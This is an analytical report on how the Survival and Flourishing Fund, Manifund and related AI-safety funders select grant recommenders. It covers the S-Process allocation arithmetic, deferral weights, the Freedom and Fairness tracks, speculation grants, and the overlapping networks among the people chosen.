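Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, was a recommender in SFF's second round of 2021. By his account, Tallinn asked candidates he thought would be good at the job whether they wanted to take part. The other funders either had some input or left the choice to him. Tallinn then chose the final group using several rules of thumb and a source of randomness. He wanted varied perspectives and a mix of new and returning recommenders.

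SFF's records match the parts of this account that they cover. *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) reports six recommenders and three funders: Tallinn, Jed McCaleb (a cryptocurrency entrepreneur), and the Casey and Family Foundation. Mowshowitz put the money at $9.6 million, and *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives $9.609 million. At least one of the six recommenders, Oliver Habryka, had also served in the previous round, according to *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). But the H2 announcement does not explain how Tallinn chose the group, so Mowshowitz's account is the only evidence that the choice was partly random.

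Mowshowitz did not say how the randomness worked or what it was for. Tallinn asked people before making his final choice, so he may have had more willing candidates than places and drawn lots among those he could not rank. A draw also stops a funder from choosing the same favourites every time, but it can only pick people who are already on his own list.

At least three of SFF's twelve recommenders in 2025 had also served in 2024, each on the same track. The number may be higher, because half of the 2024 group stayed anonymous.

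The rules on conflicts of interest make it easier to invite people who know many of the applicants. In 2021 the recommenders declared their conflicts at the start and voted on them as a group. Someone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not otherwise join the discussion or fund it. This usually did the applicant little harm, because one enthusiastic recommender was enough to get it a grant. Losing the member who knows a project best could hurt the project more on a committee that averages scores. Applicants are less protected if the recommenders all know the same people, since an applicant with ties to five of the six has only one recommender left who could fund it.

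Recommenders also need a good deal of time. The 2021 group had three long meetings and an optional fourth, besides many hours of reading. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) that by 2024 recommenders had well over 100 applications to evaluate, several times as many as in 2021, but no more time to do it. He compared the work to blitz chess. SFF recommenders have to finish before the last meeting, whereas a Future Fund regrantor could skip a busy month and find a project later.

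### Reserving places for freedom and fairness

In 2024 SFF divided its recommenders into three tracks, with six people on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track and three on the Fairness Track. Recommenders on the Freedom Track look for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority in governments or companies, and those on the Fairness Track look for ways to use AI to help people with little power.

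Mowshowitz, who returned that year as a Freedom recommender, wrote of concern that the usual process gave freedom too little weight. At the first session, he asked how much he should favour applications about it and was told to give it some emphasis but still consider everything else. Few applications made a strong case on those grounds, so he looked at all of them and ranked those few higher.

All twelve recommenders could evaluate every eligible application, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tried to change where the money went more through its choice of recommenders than by restricting what they could fund. This seems to have worked in the Fairness Track. SFF's 2024 grant list shows that nine organisations, five of them university groups, received money from the Fairness recommenders and none from recommenders on the other two tracks. These nine received $2.1 million of the $2.26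 million that the Fairness recommenders directed. Some Main Track recommenders may also have liked these projects but spent their money elsewhere because the Fairness recommenders were already funding them. But if SFF had appointed three more Main Track recommenders instead of the Fairness recommenders, most of the nine would probably have received much less.

The division also meant that Mowshowitz could compare notes with only two other recommenders, down from five in 2021, which made it hard to share out more than 100 applications. Giving a minority view its own panel protects that view from being outvoted, but it also gives the panel's members fewer chances to persuade colleagues or learn from them.

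### The call for names in 2026

For 2026, SFF kept the three tracks, with the same number of recommenders on each, and added three theme rounds on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment (using technology to improve people's bodies and minds). SFF announced that each theme round would have its own recommenders with relevant expertise and about $2 million to $4 million to distribute.

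The aim was to support work that might not have been funded in earlier rounds. That made finding recommenders harder. Tallinn and SFF's staff knew many people in AI safety, but a good judge of AI safety groups may know nothing about stem cells or carbon capture. So SFF published a post asking readers to suggest people, or networks where it could look for them.

The post listed the expertise SFF wanted. For the self-enhancement round, this included embryonic stem cells, mRNA treatments, brain-computer interfaces, and brain preservation and scanning. For animal welfare, SFF was interested in people who used AI to help animals or who argued that AI systems should value them. It wanted Freedom recommenders who knew about legal and political work to break up concentrations of power or protect free speech. For the Fairness Track, it wanted people with experience of resisting AI monopolies or speaking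 up for the majority of the world's people, who live outside rich Western countries. The post listed no expertise for the Main Track, which had the most recommenders and the largest estimated budget.

To suggest someone, readers only had to email a name to a member of staff. This took a few minutes, so it avoided the demands on applicants' time that had worried Jonas Vollmer at EA Funds. But a name gives SFF little information about a candidate. Candidates at the Future Fund had at least recommended a grant, and EA Funds' applicants had done a work test. SFF would have to judge someone it didn't know by their reputation or by talking to them.

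SFF also kept the final choice private. Its staff draw up a list of candidates with the round's funders and then invite people from it. SFF does not mention a random draw in its 2026 guidance. It also does not seem to have published how many names readers sent or whether it invited any of them, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the public call widened the list.

SFF published the request where people interested in AI safety gather, which is an unlikely place to find a climate scientist. SFF partly makes up for this by asking for networks as well as names, because a reader who knows no suitable climate expert may still know a professional society or mailing list in which to find one.

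### How estimates become grants

Each recommender draws a marginal value function for every applicant instead of voting on applications. This curve shows the value of one more dollar depending on how much the applicant already has. In 2021, recommenders set three numbers for each curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would be useless, and how far the line between those points bent.

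This made some opinions hard to express. Suppose a group needs $100,000 and has no use for more. If a recommender draws a straight line that reaches zero at $100,000, the last few thousand dollars are rated almost worthless, and the money goes to another applicant before the group has all it needs. Moving the end point to $200,000 fixes this, but the group may then receive too much. Mowshowitz noticed that this rewarded applicants for claiming they could spend more. By 2024 recommenders could build a curve from several straight pieces, so they could rate the first $100,000 very highly and anything beyond it at close to nothing.

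The software then gives each recommender turns, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained. On each turn, it assigns $1,000 of that recommender's money to the applicant with the highest value on that person's curves, given what the applicant has already received. The recommenders look at the result, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and can change their curves as often as they like until the last meeting ends.

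Suppose there are two recommenders, A and B, and three applicants, X, Y and Z. A values the first dollar given to X at 10, and the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. A values the first dollar given to Y at 5, with the value of additional dollars falling to zero at $100,000, and sees no value in funding Z. B sees value only in funding Z, and thinks it could use up to $250,000.

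If A has $200,000 to direct, the first $100,000 goes to X, because each of those dollars is worth more there than the first dollar to Y. After that, another dollar to X is worth 5, the same as the first dollar to Y. The software splits A's other $100,000 evenly between them, so X ends up with $150,000 and Y with $50,000. Another dollar to either would then be worth 2.5. B has $100,000 and gives it all to Z.

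| | A directs $200,000, B $100,000 | A directs $100,000, B $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| X | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Y | $50,000 | $0 |
| Z | $100,000 | $200,000 |

Swapping the two budgets eliminates Y's grant and doubles Z's, even though neither recommender's views have changed. A still thinks Y is worth funding, but A's money runs out just as Y becomes as good a use of it as X.

The grants also depend on how much the recommenders' preferences overlap. If A and B have $200,000 and $100,000, as in the first case, but B values only X, up to $200,000, then B's money pays for half of X. This leaves A with more for Y, which receives $100,000 instead of $50,000, even though B sees no value in it. Z gets nothing. When a funder invites two people with the same favourite, some of the money goes to their next choices, so the favourite's grant does not simply double. Inviting people with a variety of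 perspectives, as Tallinn tried to do, adds first choices that nobody else in the group would have funded.

### Deferral weights

A recommender's deferral weight is the amount of money a funder allocates according to that person's views. SFF doesn't use the term, but the weight works much like a regrantor's budget. In the example above, each recommender's weight was the $200,000 or $100,000 they directed.

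The funder also sets these sums by drawing curves, which estimate the value of letting each recommender direct another dollar, just as the recommenders' curves estimate the value of giving an applicant another dollar. Suppose Tallinn values the first dollar that recommender C directs at 10 and the first that D directs at 5, with both values falling in a straight line to zero at $1 million. If he has $500,000 to give, C directs all of it. If he has $1.25 million, C directs $750,000 and D directs $500,000. A recommender he trusts less may therefore have no influence in a small round but considerable influence in a large one.

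In 2021 the weights were fairly even. According to Mowshowitz, the recommender who directed the most money directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least. That figure leaves out money that recommenders chose to return to the funders for later rounds, which the software let them do by treating "hold" as another applicant. With that money included, the ratio was about three to one. By comparison, the largest budget in Manifund's first round was eight times the smallest.

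The tracks have made the differences much larger. SFF estimates in advance how much each track will distribute and afterwards publishes how much its recommenders directed.

| | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimate for 2024 | $3–10 million | $1–3 million | $1–3 million |
| Directed in 2024 | $11.78 million | $3.29 million | $2.26 million |
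| Average per recommender, 2024 | $1.96 million | $1.10 million | $0.75 million |
| Estimate for 2025 | $6–12 million | $2–4 million | $2–4 million |
| Directed in 2025 | $14.97 million | $13.99 million | $1.80 million |
| Average per recommender, 2025 | $2.50 million | $4.66 million | $0.60 million |
| Estimate for 2026 | $10–20 million | $2–4 million | $2–4 million |

In 2025 the average Freedom recommender directed nearly eight times as much money as the average Fairness recommender. The Freedom Track distributed more than three times the high end of its estimated range, while the Fairness Track distributed less than the low end of its range. A recommender's influence therefore depended heavily on which track they were invited to, and people outside SFF could not have predicted this from the estimates.

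The Survival and Flourishing Fund cautioned that recommenders had often supported applications from outside their own track that year, which made the division between tracks less meaningful. Applications that requested the Freedom Track's attention received $11.82 million from all recommenders combined. Even if all of that had come from the three Freedom recommenders, who controlled about two fifths of the money, they would still have directed more than $2 million to other applications. The track's name is therefore a poor guide to what they funded.

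SFF did not explain why the Freedom Track received so much. Tallinn may have read the recommenders' estimates and decided that these three were particularly good. That year SFF also started offering some grants as matching pledges, which an organisation receives only if other donors give as well. The software rated applicants more highly if they agreed to this, and several of the Freedom Track's largest recommendations were mostly matching pledges. The Fairness recommenders may have found little they wanted to fund.

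Deciding the weights late in a round has a clear advantage over giving out budgets. Manifund can withhold a top-up from a regrantor who chose badly, but by then the regrantor has spent the first $50,000 or $100,000. SFF's funder can see what a recommender would fund before any of that money is granted. He can read the recommenders' notes, watch recordings of their discussions, and use the software to see which grants would follow from different weights. If someone's estimates look foolish, he can give them less weight, and the only loss is a place in the group. This makes it less risky to invite an unknown person, which may be part of why SFF was willing to ask the public for names.

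The disadvantage is that the funder has to judge the recommenders' estimates himself. He delegates because he lacks the time or knowledge to evaluate every applicant, and the same limits apply when he compares twelve people's opinions. He could easily trust the people who agree with him about the few organisations he knows well. He might then invite a wide range of people but mostly ignore those who would have changed his mind. But a regrantor with a fixed budget can fund something the funder finds baffling, as long as it passes his screening.

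A recommender who wanted more weight would also have a reason to skew their estimates towards Tallinn's known preferences. Mowshowitz did not see colleagues do this in 2021 and thought everyone was trying to be cooperative rather than strategic, but such skewing would have been hard for anyone to spot.

Each funder in a round weights the recommenders separately, so the same recommender can have a lot of influence over one funder's money and little over another's. In the second round of 2023, the funders were Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The Future Society, which works on AI policy, was to receive $365,000 from the institute and $11,000 from Tallinn. The two funders may have deferred to different recommenders, or Tallinn's share may have been small because the institute was already funding it.

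That year Tallinn was also the largest funder of Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with its own recommenders. Lightspeed's panel recommended $9.62 million. SFF's recommenders then recommended a further $9.16 million, taking Lightspeed's decisions into account so that applicants to both would not receive too much.

Deferral weights do not bind funders, who can make adjustments at the end of a round and can fund an organisation regardless of what the recommenders think of it. In 2023, Tallinn gave $1 million to a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round had finished. The process later arrived at a figure of $223,000 for the same group.

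### The average as an extra recommender

Each recommender's money goes to their own first choices, so an applicant that everyone likes fairly well can end up with nothing. Suppose three recommenders each have enough money for one project. Each assigns a value of 10 to a different favourite, 0 to the other two recommenders' favourites, and 8 to a fourth project. The three favourites receive all the money, although they average about 3.3 and the fourth project averages 8.

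In 2024 SFF added what it calls a synthetic mean recommender for such cases. The software averages all the recommenders' curves and treats the result as one more recommender with its own share of the money. In the example, this synthetic recommender would give its first dollar to the fourth project, which averages 8, compared with about 3.3 for each favourite.

The synthetic mean directed $1.69 million in 2024, a little more than the average for the twelve people. Most of this went to organisations that at least one track also supported, but three organisations received a total of $194,000 from the mean and nothing from the tracks. In 2025 the mean directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total.

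This gives every recommender some influence, however little the funder defers to them. If the twelve people invited in 2025 had equal shares in the average, each accounted for about $300,000 of the money it directed, though none could spend that sum alone. Mowshowitz noted that, with the average, all of a recommender's evaluations counted, including those of applicants they would never have funded with their own share.

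A simple average would also give recommenders a reason to inflate their numbers, because someone who doubled them all would count twice as much as before. This problem doesn't arise when the software spends one person's money, because only the relative sizes of that person's numbers matter. If A doubled every value in the earlier example, A's grants would be the same. SFF said in 2025 that it weighted the average so that each recommender had the same influence, which should remove any reason to exaggerate.

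### How SFF chooses Speculators

Recommenders mostly consider only applications that an earlier group has approved. SFF had no such filter in 2021, but since then applicants have needed a speculation grant to be sure of consideration. This is an early grant that one person can approve without waiting for the round. According to Mowshowitz, the threshold in 2024 was $10,000. More than 95 per cent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. Recommenders can add applications that have not, but rarely do.

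Tallinn or one of SFF's advisers chooses the Speculators, who award these grants. SFF does not appear to offer a public way to apply for the role. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled that Tallinn had invited him to join the new programme "along with a bunch of other nerds" and given him $200,000 to direct. The Speculators then had about $4 million between them, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, which would have been enough for 20 people if each had started with the same amount as Aaronson.

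According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, the Speculators' combined budget had grown to about $20 million by February 2025. The average budget was larger than the typical one, so a few Speculators probably had considerably more than the rest. SFF has not published how it sets a new Speculator's starting budget.

After that, a formula changes the budgets. Suppose a Speculator called Alice starts with $200,000 and recommends a grant of $50,000, which leaves her with $150,000. In the next round, SFF's recommenders compare that grant with the most valuable dollar Tallinn gave in the round, and estimate that Alice's $50,000 did as much good as 33,000 such dollars. Tallinn then decides how much to add to the Speculators' budgets in total. If he chooses three times the total estimated value of their grants, Alice receives $99,000 and her budget rises to $249,000.

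Alice's gain also depends on the other Speculators. Suppose that only she and Ben have made grants, of $50,000 each, and that the recommenders value Ben's at 17,000 of the best dollars. With Alice's valued at 33,000, the two grants are worth 50,000 together. If Tallinn puts back the $100,000 they spent, they receive $2 for each unit of value. Alice gets $66,000 and Ben gets $34,000, so her budget grows by $16,000 and his shrinks by the same amount. Tallinn can enlarge the programme by putting back more than the Speculators spent, or shrink it by putting back less.

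SFF thus gives top-ups by a published rule, whereas Manifund's staff decide case by case. Some Speculators are also recommenders, so to keep them from favoring their own grants, the software leaves out their opinions when it calculates the value of those grants.

But the recommenders make their estimates within months, often before a project has produced much. A Speculator's budget therefore grows when the recommenders agree with their choices, and a Speculator who backs a project the recommenders see no promise in will lose money even if it later does very well. In 2024 a research group at the Australian National University received $480,000 in speculation grants, but the recommenders later arrived at only $32,000 for it. The Speculators who backed the group probably got back much less than they had spent, whether or not they were right. Speculators can still make such grants if they accept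 a smaller budget afterwards.

Speculators may matter most because of the applications they do not fund. Mowshowitz, who has been a speculator, found their decisions a strong filter for quality and partly credited them for the better applications he saw in 2024. There are around 40 speculators, and an applicant needs to convince only one. But if none of them understands an applicant's work, a recommender who would have understood it may never give it proper consideration.

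This was a particular risk for the 2026 theme rounds. SFF looked for recommenders who knew about climate change, animal welfare or human enhancement, but appointed no specialised Speculators for those subjects. It told the existing Speculators to keep the new aims in mind and let them move an application to the theme round that suited it best. The Speculators who screened AI safety projects therefore also decided which climate projects were guaranteed to reach the climate experts.

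The two groups overlap a good deal. Eighteen Speculators had agreed by February 2025 to let SFF publish their names, and at least seven of them have also been recommenders, including five in that year's round. SFF may use the Speculators' grants to find good recommenders, much as EA Funds tried out guest managers before making some of them permanent. But SFF has not said that it does this, and Tallinn and his advisers may simply choose the same people for both roles.

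## What backgrounds and networks the people chosen share

Most of the people whose names are public were already working in AI safety or effective altruism when these programmes chose them. Several have served more than one programme, and some had received grants from the programme that later asked them to direct its money.

### Counting the published rosters

The table below covers groups whose members are publicly named. It gives each person's job as listed in the programme's announcement. "Earlier grantmaking" means any previous role in choosing or recommending grants, at these programmes or elsewhere. "Earlier funding" means that the person, or an organisation they ran, had already received money from the same programme. "At least" marks a count that fuller biographies might raise.

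The LTFF closed in August 2026 and has no current team, so the table includes the fund that replaced it. The table leaves out Manifund's 14 regrantors from 2023 because Manifund's launch post didn't include their biographies.

| Group | Named | Main occupation | Earlier grantmaking | Earlier funding from the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF managers, 2021 | 3 of 3 | 2 researchers, 1 head of a website | 3 | Not stated |
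| LTFF guests, 2021 | 3 of 3 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Transformative AI Fund, 2026 | 1 of 1 | Grantmaker | 1 | Not stated |
| Manifund's first ten, 2025 | 10 of 10 | 6 at research or support groups, 2 at AI companies, 1 at a funder, 1 independent | At least 4 | At least 3 |
| SFF, first half of 2021 | 4 of 6 | Not stated | At least 1 | Not established |
| SFF, second half of 2021 | 3 of 6 | Not stated | At least 1 | At least 1 |
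| SFF, 2024 | 6 of 12 | Not stated | At least 2 | Not established |
| SFF, 2025 | 9 of 12 | Not stated | At least 5 | At least 4 |
| SFF, 2026 | 3 of 12, from their own writing | Not stated | At least 1 | At least 1 |

The LTFF's three permanent managers in 2021 each had a job close to AI safety and a past tie to an effective altruist organisation. All three had studied computer science, and two had worked as traders, according to the biographies that Vollmer and Deere published. Bergal was a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop, and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy and at Alameda Research, the trading firm of FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Gleave was writing a doctorate on AI safety and had led a student group linked to 80,000 Hours. Habryka ran the discussion site LessWrong and had been strategic director of CEA's American branch.

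This kind of overlap also occurs outside AI. EA Funds used the same selection process for its Animal Welfare Fund, and three of that fund's six managers had co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship. Two of the six worked at Farmed Animal Funders, a group of large donors. Searching by nomination probably contributed to the overlap, but both fields are also small, and people who stay in a small field tend to work together eventually.

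Manifund's first ten regrantors of 2025 came from a wider range of employers. Manifund listed nine of them at nine different organisations and the tenth, Richard Ngo, as an independent researcher. Nanda worked at Google DeepMind and Besiroglu at Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments for training AI. Others worked at groups that test AI systems, forecast AI progress or support AI safety researchers. At least four had made grants before: O'Gara at Longview, Larsen at the LTFF, and Becker and Nanda in earlier Manifund rounds.

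SFF names its recommenders without giving biographies, but many are public figures. The six it named in 2024 included the blogger Scott Alexander, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd, and Deger Turan, who heads the forecasting site Metaculus. In 2025 it named university researchers such as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, as well as the podcast host Nathan Labenz. Irene Solaiman, who served in both years, worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Technical AI safety researchers therefore dominated SFF's panels less than they did the LTFF's committee.

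### People who served several programmes

| Person | EA Funds | Manifund | SFF | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Beckstead | Manager until 2018; appointing committee, 2021 | | | Led the FTX Future Fund |
| Oliver Habryka | LTFF manager until 2026 | On the 2026 wish list | Recommender, 2020 and 2021; Speculator | Founded Lightcone Commons |
| Evan Hubinger | LTFF guest in 2021, later permanent | Regrantor from 2023 | | |
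| Thomas Larsen | LTFF manager, about 2024 | Regrantor, 2025 | | |
| Richard Ngo | | Regrantor, 2025; on the 2026 wish list | | Evaluator at Lightcone Commons |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | | | Recommender, 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026; Speculator | Evaluator at Lightcone Commons |

Habryka has the most links. He was one of only two recommenders named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020), and he served again in both 2021 rounds while he was an LTFF manager. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that he had helped distribute more than $150 million through SFF, the LTFF and two other programmes. Lightcone Commons says on its page that it recruits "thinkers with strong track records". In a small field, a funder using that criterion will keep finding the same people.

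Organisations connect the programmes too. Beth Barnes, a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2021, later founded METR, where the LTFF manager Lawrence Chan and the Manifund regrantor Joel Becker have both worked. In 2024 or 2025, SFF recommended grants to at least four of the nine organisations that employed Manifund's first ten regrantors of 2025: METR, Apollo Research, Longview and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group where Larsen worked. SFF also recommended $72,000 in 2024 for Impact Academy, which was co-founded by Lowe Lundin, the head of the Transformative AI Fund.

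Some of these ties were to organisations that were asking the same panel for money. In the first half of 2021, Habryka served on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) panel with Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts, where Bergal worked. In that round, SFF recommended $303,000 for AI Impacts, $675,000 for the LTFF and $1,055,000 for LessWrong. In the second half of the year, the LTFF and Lightcone Infrastructure, which by then ran LessWrong, together received about $2.3 million, nearly a quarter of the round.

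SFF's conflict rule kept recommenders from funding organisations they were tied to, so Habryka's colleagues on the panel must have provided this support. They may have thought these were excellent projects, as many people in the field did. But the rule did little to offset the advantage of being familiar to the panel. They had spent hours in meetings with Habryka and could ask him questions about LessWrong, while the head of an unknown organisation had only a written application and perhaps one call.

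The rule can also work against an applicant. Two of SFF's six Main Track recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If SFF still applied the rule it had in 2021, neither could have given the institute anything. That may partly explain why only $46,000 of the institute's $1.6 million came through the Main Track.

### From recipient to regrantor

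Manifund says that many of its 2025 regrantors started out as its grantees. It gives Besiroglu, Thiergart and Hobbhahn as examples, so at least three of the first ten regrantors had been grantees. Besiroglu was at the research group Epoch when he was a grantee, and Thiergart was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Similarly, SFF recommended money in 2024 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Cambridge programme that Ó hÉigeartaigh directed, and the Balsa Policy Institute, which Mowshowitz founded. All four people who ran these organisations were recommenders in 2025, although Mowshowitz had already been one for years. Liron Shapira, a 2026 recommender who hosts a show about AI risk, has a tie to a different programme, Manifund. He mentions in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026) that Manifund is his fiscal sponsor, meaning that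 it receives tax-deductible donations on his behalf.

One advantage of choosing former grantees is that the funder has already seen how they use money and whether they keep their promises, which is better evidence than a reference. Former grantees also know what it is like to wait for a decision, and will often know other people who need funding. But if a regrantor's first grants go to people they know, and the funder picks its next regrantors from those recipients, the programme can grow for years without reaching beyond its original network. How far this happens depends on how many grants go to strangers. Manifund lets anyone post a project, so some of its grantees will have come from outside that network.

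Some regrantors also give money to organizations where other current regrantors work. In May 2025, a month after Manifund announced Larsen's budget, Nanda, Kidd and Chen each gave $5,000 to the AI Futures Project, where Larsen worked. By December, Lauren Mangla, another of the ten, worked there too. She and Larsen both gave money to Lightcone Infrastructure that year, and each disclosed a connection in their public explanation. The sums to the AI Futures Project were small, and the disclosures let donors judge for themselves, but the disclosures also show close ties between the people giving money and those receiving it.

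### Did effective altruism shape SFF's 2021 round?

*Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* gives the most detailed criticism of a shared outlook among recommenders. Zvi Mowshowitz, who was a recommender in the second round of 2021, argued that effective altruist reputations, relationships and ways of thinking had largely captured that round. SFF has no formal tie to the effective altruism movement, and Mowshowitz does not consider himself an effective altruist. He found that most of the other recommenders reasoned as effective altruists do, whether or not they called themselves that. Another recommender shared many of his concerns, but he thought the two of them had mostly failed to get their main points across.

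He attributed this more to how busy people judge strangers than to favouritism. The recommenders had little time and largely knew one another, so they relied heavily on general impressions of who was competent. A vague doubt could badly damage an application. Projects passed easily if they fitted a familiar account of how to do good, but applicants had to explain unusual ones. He advised applicants to associate with insiders, as long as they did not create an obvious conflict of interest, though he disliked that this would help.

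Mowshowitz said that most of the money went to organisations with explicit effective altruist branding, among which he counted Lightcone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s list of grants roughly supports this if one counts broadly. About $4.8 million of the $9.6 million went to projects whose money passed through CEA or the Effective Altruism Foundation, and adding Lightcone brings the share to 59 per cent. However, some projects may have used these charities only to receive donations, and a narrower definition would give a much lower figure. The total includes $2.1 million for two of EA Funds' own funds, so SFF's recommenders were partly leaving the choice of grants to another programme's managers.

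Mowshowitz himself praised the other recommenders' effort and honesty, and said his objection was to their starting assumptions. When a reader questioned his use of the word "horrifying", he quoted the full passage, which describes how the grants would look to someone who rejected those assumptions. An effective altruist could also reply to this criticism that the movement had spent years building organisations to reduce risks from AI, so a funder with that aim would naturally support many of them. The grants alone don't show whether the recommenders favoured these groups because they were familiar or because they were better.

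SFF has since widened its panels, most clearly by creating the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, but the shortage of time has got worse. Mowshowitz wrote that recommenders in 2026 faced more than 200 applications and were supposed to spend 30 hours on the round, which is less than nine minutes per application, before any meetings. He spent longer than he was supposed to and already knew many of the applicants from earlier rounds, but still felt short of time. A newcomer from another field would have had a much harder job, so the time limit favours recommenders who already know the applicants, however widely SFF searches.

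### Subject and place

In 2021, EA Funds preferred generalists to specialists when choosing LTFF managers because the fund received few applications outside AI and broad long-term strategy. This makes sensible use of a small team's time, but the reasoning is partly circular. A biologist who sees three managers with computing degrees may not apply, which gives the fund even less reason to appoint a biologist.

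Ozzie Gooen similarly said that Manifund's first regrantors seemed "very AI safety focused", and he wanted more attention to reforming effective altruism's own institutions. Chen agreed that reform was important but doubted that regrantors could achieve it from outside, and suggested that Manifund might consider it after growing. The regrantors' narrow focus may be an advantage for donors who mainly want to reduce risks from AI, because regrantors who know one field well can compare its projects more easily.

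By 2025, Manifund's staff were also trying to cover more places than the 2023 group had. It is hard to tell how well they did, because they announced the new regrantors' employers but not their cities. An employer is a poor guide to where someone lives, especially in a field where many people work remotely. In the LTFF's argument over whether its chair should live in the Bay Area, by contrast, outsiders could check where the chair lived.

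### Which differences bring in new grants?

People can differ in age, sex, nationality, where they live, whom they know and what they believe. A funder might value each of these differences for a different reason, including fairness. But contacts matter most directly for finding new grants, because a regrantor who knows nobody outside the group will hear about the same projects as its other members.

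People who differ in identity or location help the search mainly when they also have different contacts. Manifund put Noah Birnbaum, a student, on its 2026 wish list because of his network. He may well know promising people whom older regrantors would never meet, but he was working at Constellation, an AI safety research centre where Mangla worked when she became a regrantor. Similarly, at least three of the five people Manifund listed for policy worked at organisations that SFF had funded in 2025.

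Where a regrantor lives matters less if their contacts extend beyond their own city. Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney, and was its only backer among the regrantors. He wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his view of the group. A regrantor in Sydney might have found it sooner, but Becker was well connected enough to find it from elsewhere. A regrantor who moves from Berkeley to London may still get most of their ideas from friends in Berkeley.

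Manifund's public list of grants gives a rough measure of how often regrantors funded the same projects. Grouped by project title, its 146 grants in the 2025 cycle went to 88 projects. Only 25 projects had more than one regrantor, but they received about $1.28 million of the $1.98 million total. This overstates the overlap, because it includes projects that one person funded almost alone. For instance, Gavin Leech gave $97,000 to a film about people gradually losing control to AI, and Chen added $3,000. Excluding the largest backer of each project leaves about $480,000, or a quarter of the total.

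The overlap had more than one cause. Forethought, which studies how society might handle the arrival of very powerful AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors in February 2026. Nanda had asked it to apply, and Ethan Perez said its work had strongly influenced his own research. Every regrantor can see a project once it is on Manifund's website, so later grants may reflect agreement about its quality more than shared friendships. A project may also need more money than one regrantor can give. Still, if a donor funds a fifth regrantor to find unknown projects, a grant to a group that four others already support does little to meet that goal.

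Differences of opinion among recommenders rarely bring a project to the funder's notice, but they can affect whether anyone supports it once it has applied. Mowshowitz wrote that any one of the 2021 recommenders, if given control of all the money, would have returned a substantial part of it because they did not see enough good uses for it. Together, the six spent almost all of it. The extra grants came from the same pool of applications, so they resulted from the panel's wider range of judgements.

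SFF's 2024 list shows no speculation grant for eight of the nine organisations that only the Fairness Track supported, although almost every other organisation on the list had one. The Fairness recommenders therefore seem to have supported groups that the Speculators had passed over or never considered. SFF has not explained how these applications reached the Fairness recommenders.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list for 2025, only three organisations received money from the Fairness Track and nothing from the other two tracks. All three had speculation grants, and they accounted for $506,000 of the $1.8 million the track directed, compared with $2.1 million of $2.26 million a year earlier. The Fairness panel's tastes may have moved closer to everyone else's, or it may have received fewer unusual applications. If it had become harder to get funded without the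 Speculators' approval, choosing recommenders with different views would have done less to widen the range of grants, because people from the older network would already have narrowed the list.

### What anonymity hides

The FTX Future Fund, the largest of these programmes, never published its list of more than 100 regrantors, so nobody can do a similar count for it. Its regrantors may have been much more varied than Manifund's or SFF's people, as the fund's staff intended, or mostly the same people.

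SFF had 36 places for recommenders across its two 2021 rounds and its 2024 and 2025 rounds. It named the people who held 22 of them and left the other 14 anonymous, so turnover is unclear. At least three recommenders served in both 2024 and 2025, but the number could in principle be as high as twelve.

The unnamed recommenders may also differ from the named ones. People who write publicly about AI or run charities have less to lose from being named. Employees of AI companies or governments may need privacy, as may anyone who does not want friends asking for money. If so, writers and charity leaders make up a smaller share of SFF's panels than the published names suggest.

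The effect is stronger for 2026, since SFF does not appear to have published that year's names. Shapira, Mowshowitz and a third recommender, who wrote the critical post *SFF is very suboptimal*, are known only because they chose to write about the round, so their backgrounds are weak evidence about the other nine. SFF added recommenders for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement that year, and none of them appears to have come forward. They are the most likely to come from outside the usual circle.

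## Whether these selection methods find good grantmakers

None of these funders appears to have published a test of whether its selection method finds better grantmakers than another method would. Research on ordinary hiring gives moderate support to work tests and structured interviews, and less to personal recommendations. Manifund has published the most about how its regrantors' grants turned out, but a few successes are weak evidence that it chose the right people. When big successes are rare, a funder may need years and dozens of grants to tell a good regrantor from an ordinary one.

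### What hiring research has found

Psychologists judge a selection method by its validity, the correlation between people's scores and their job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. A validity of 0 means the scores don't predict performance at all, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares its average validities across many jobs with the standard estimates from 1998.

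| Method | 1998 estimate | Newer estimate | Level exceeded in about nine settings out of ten | Chance of picking the better of two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

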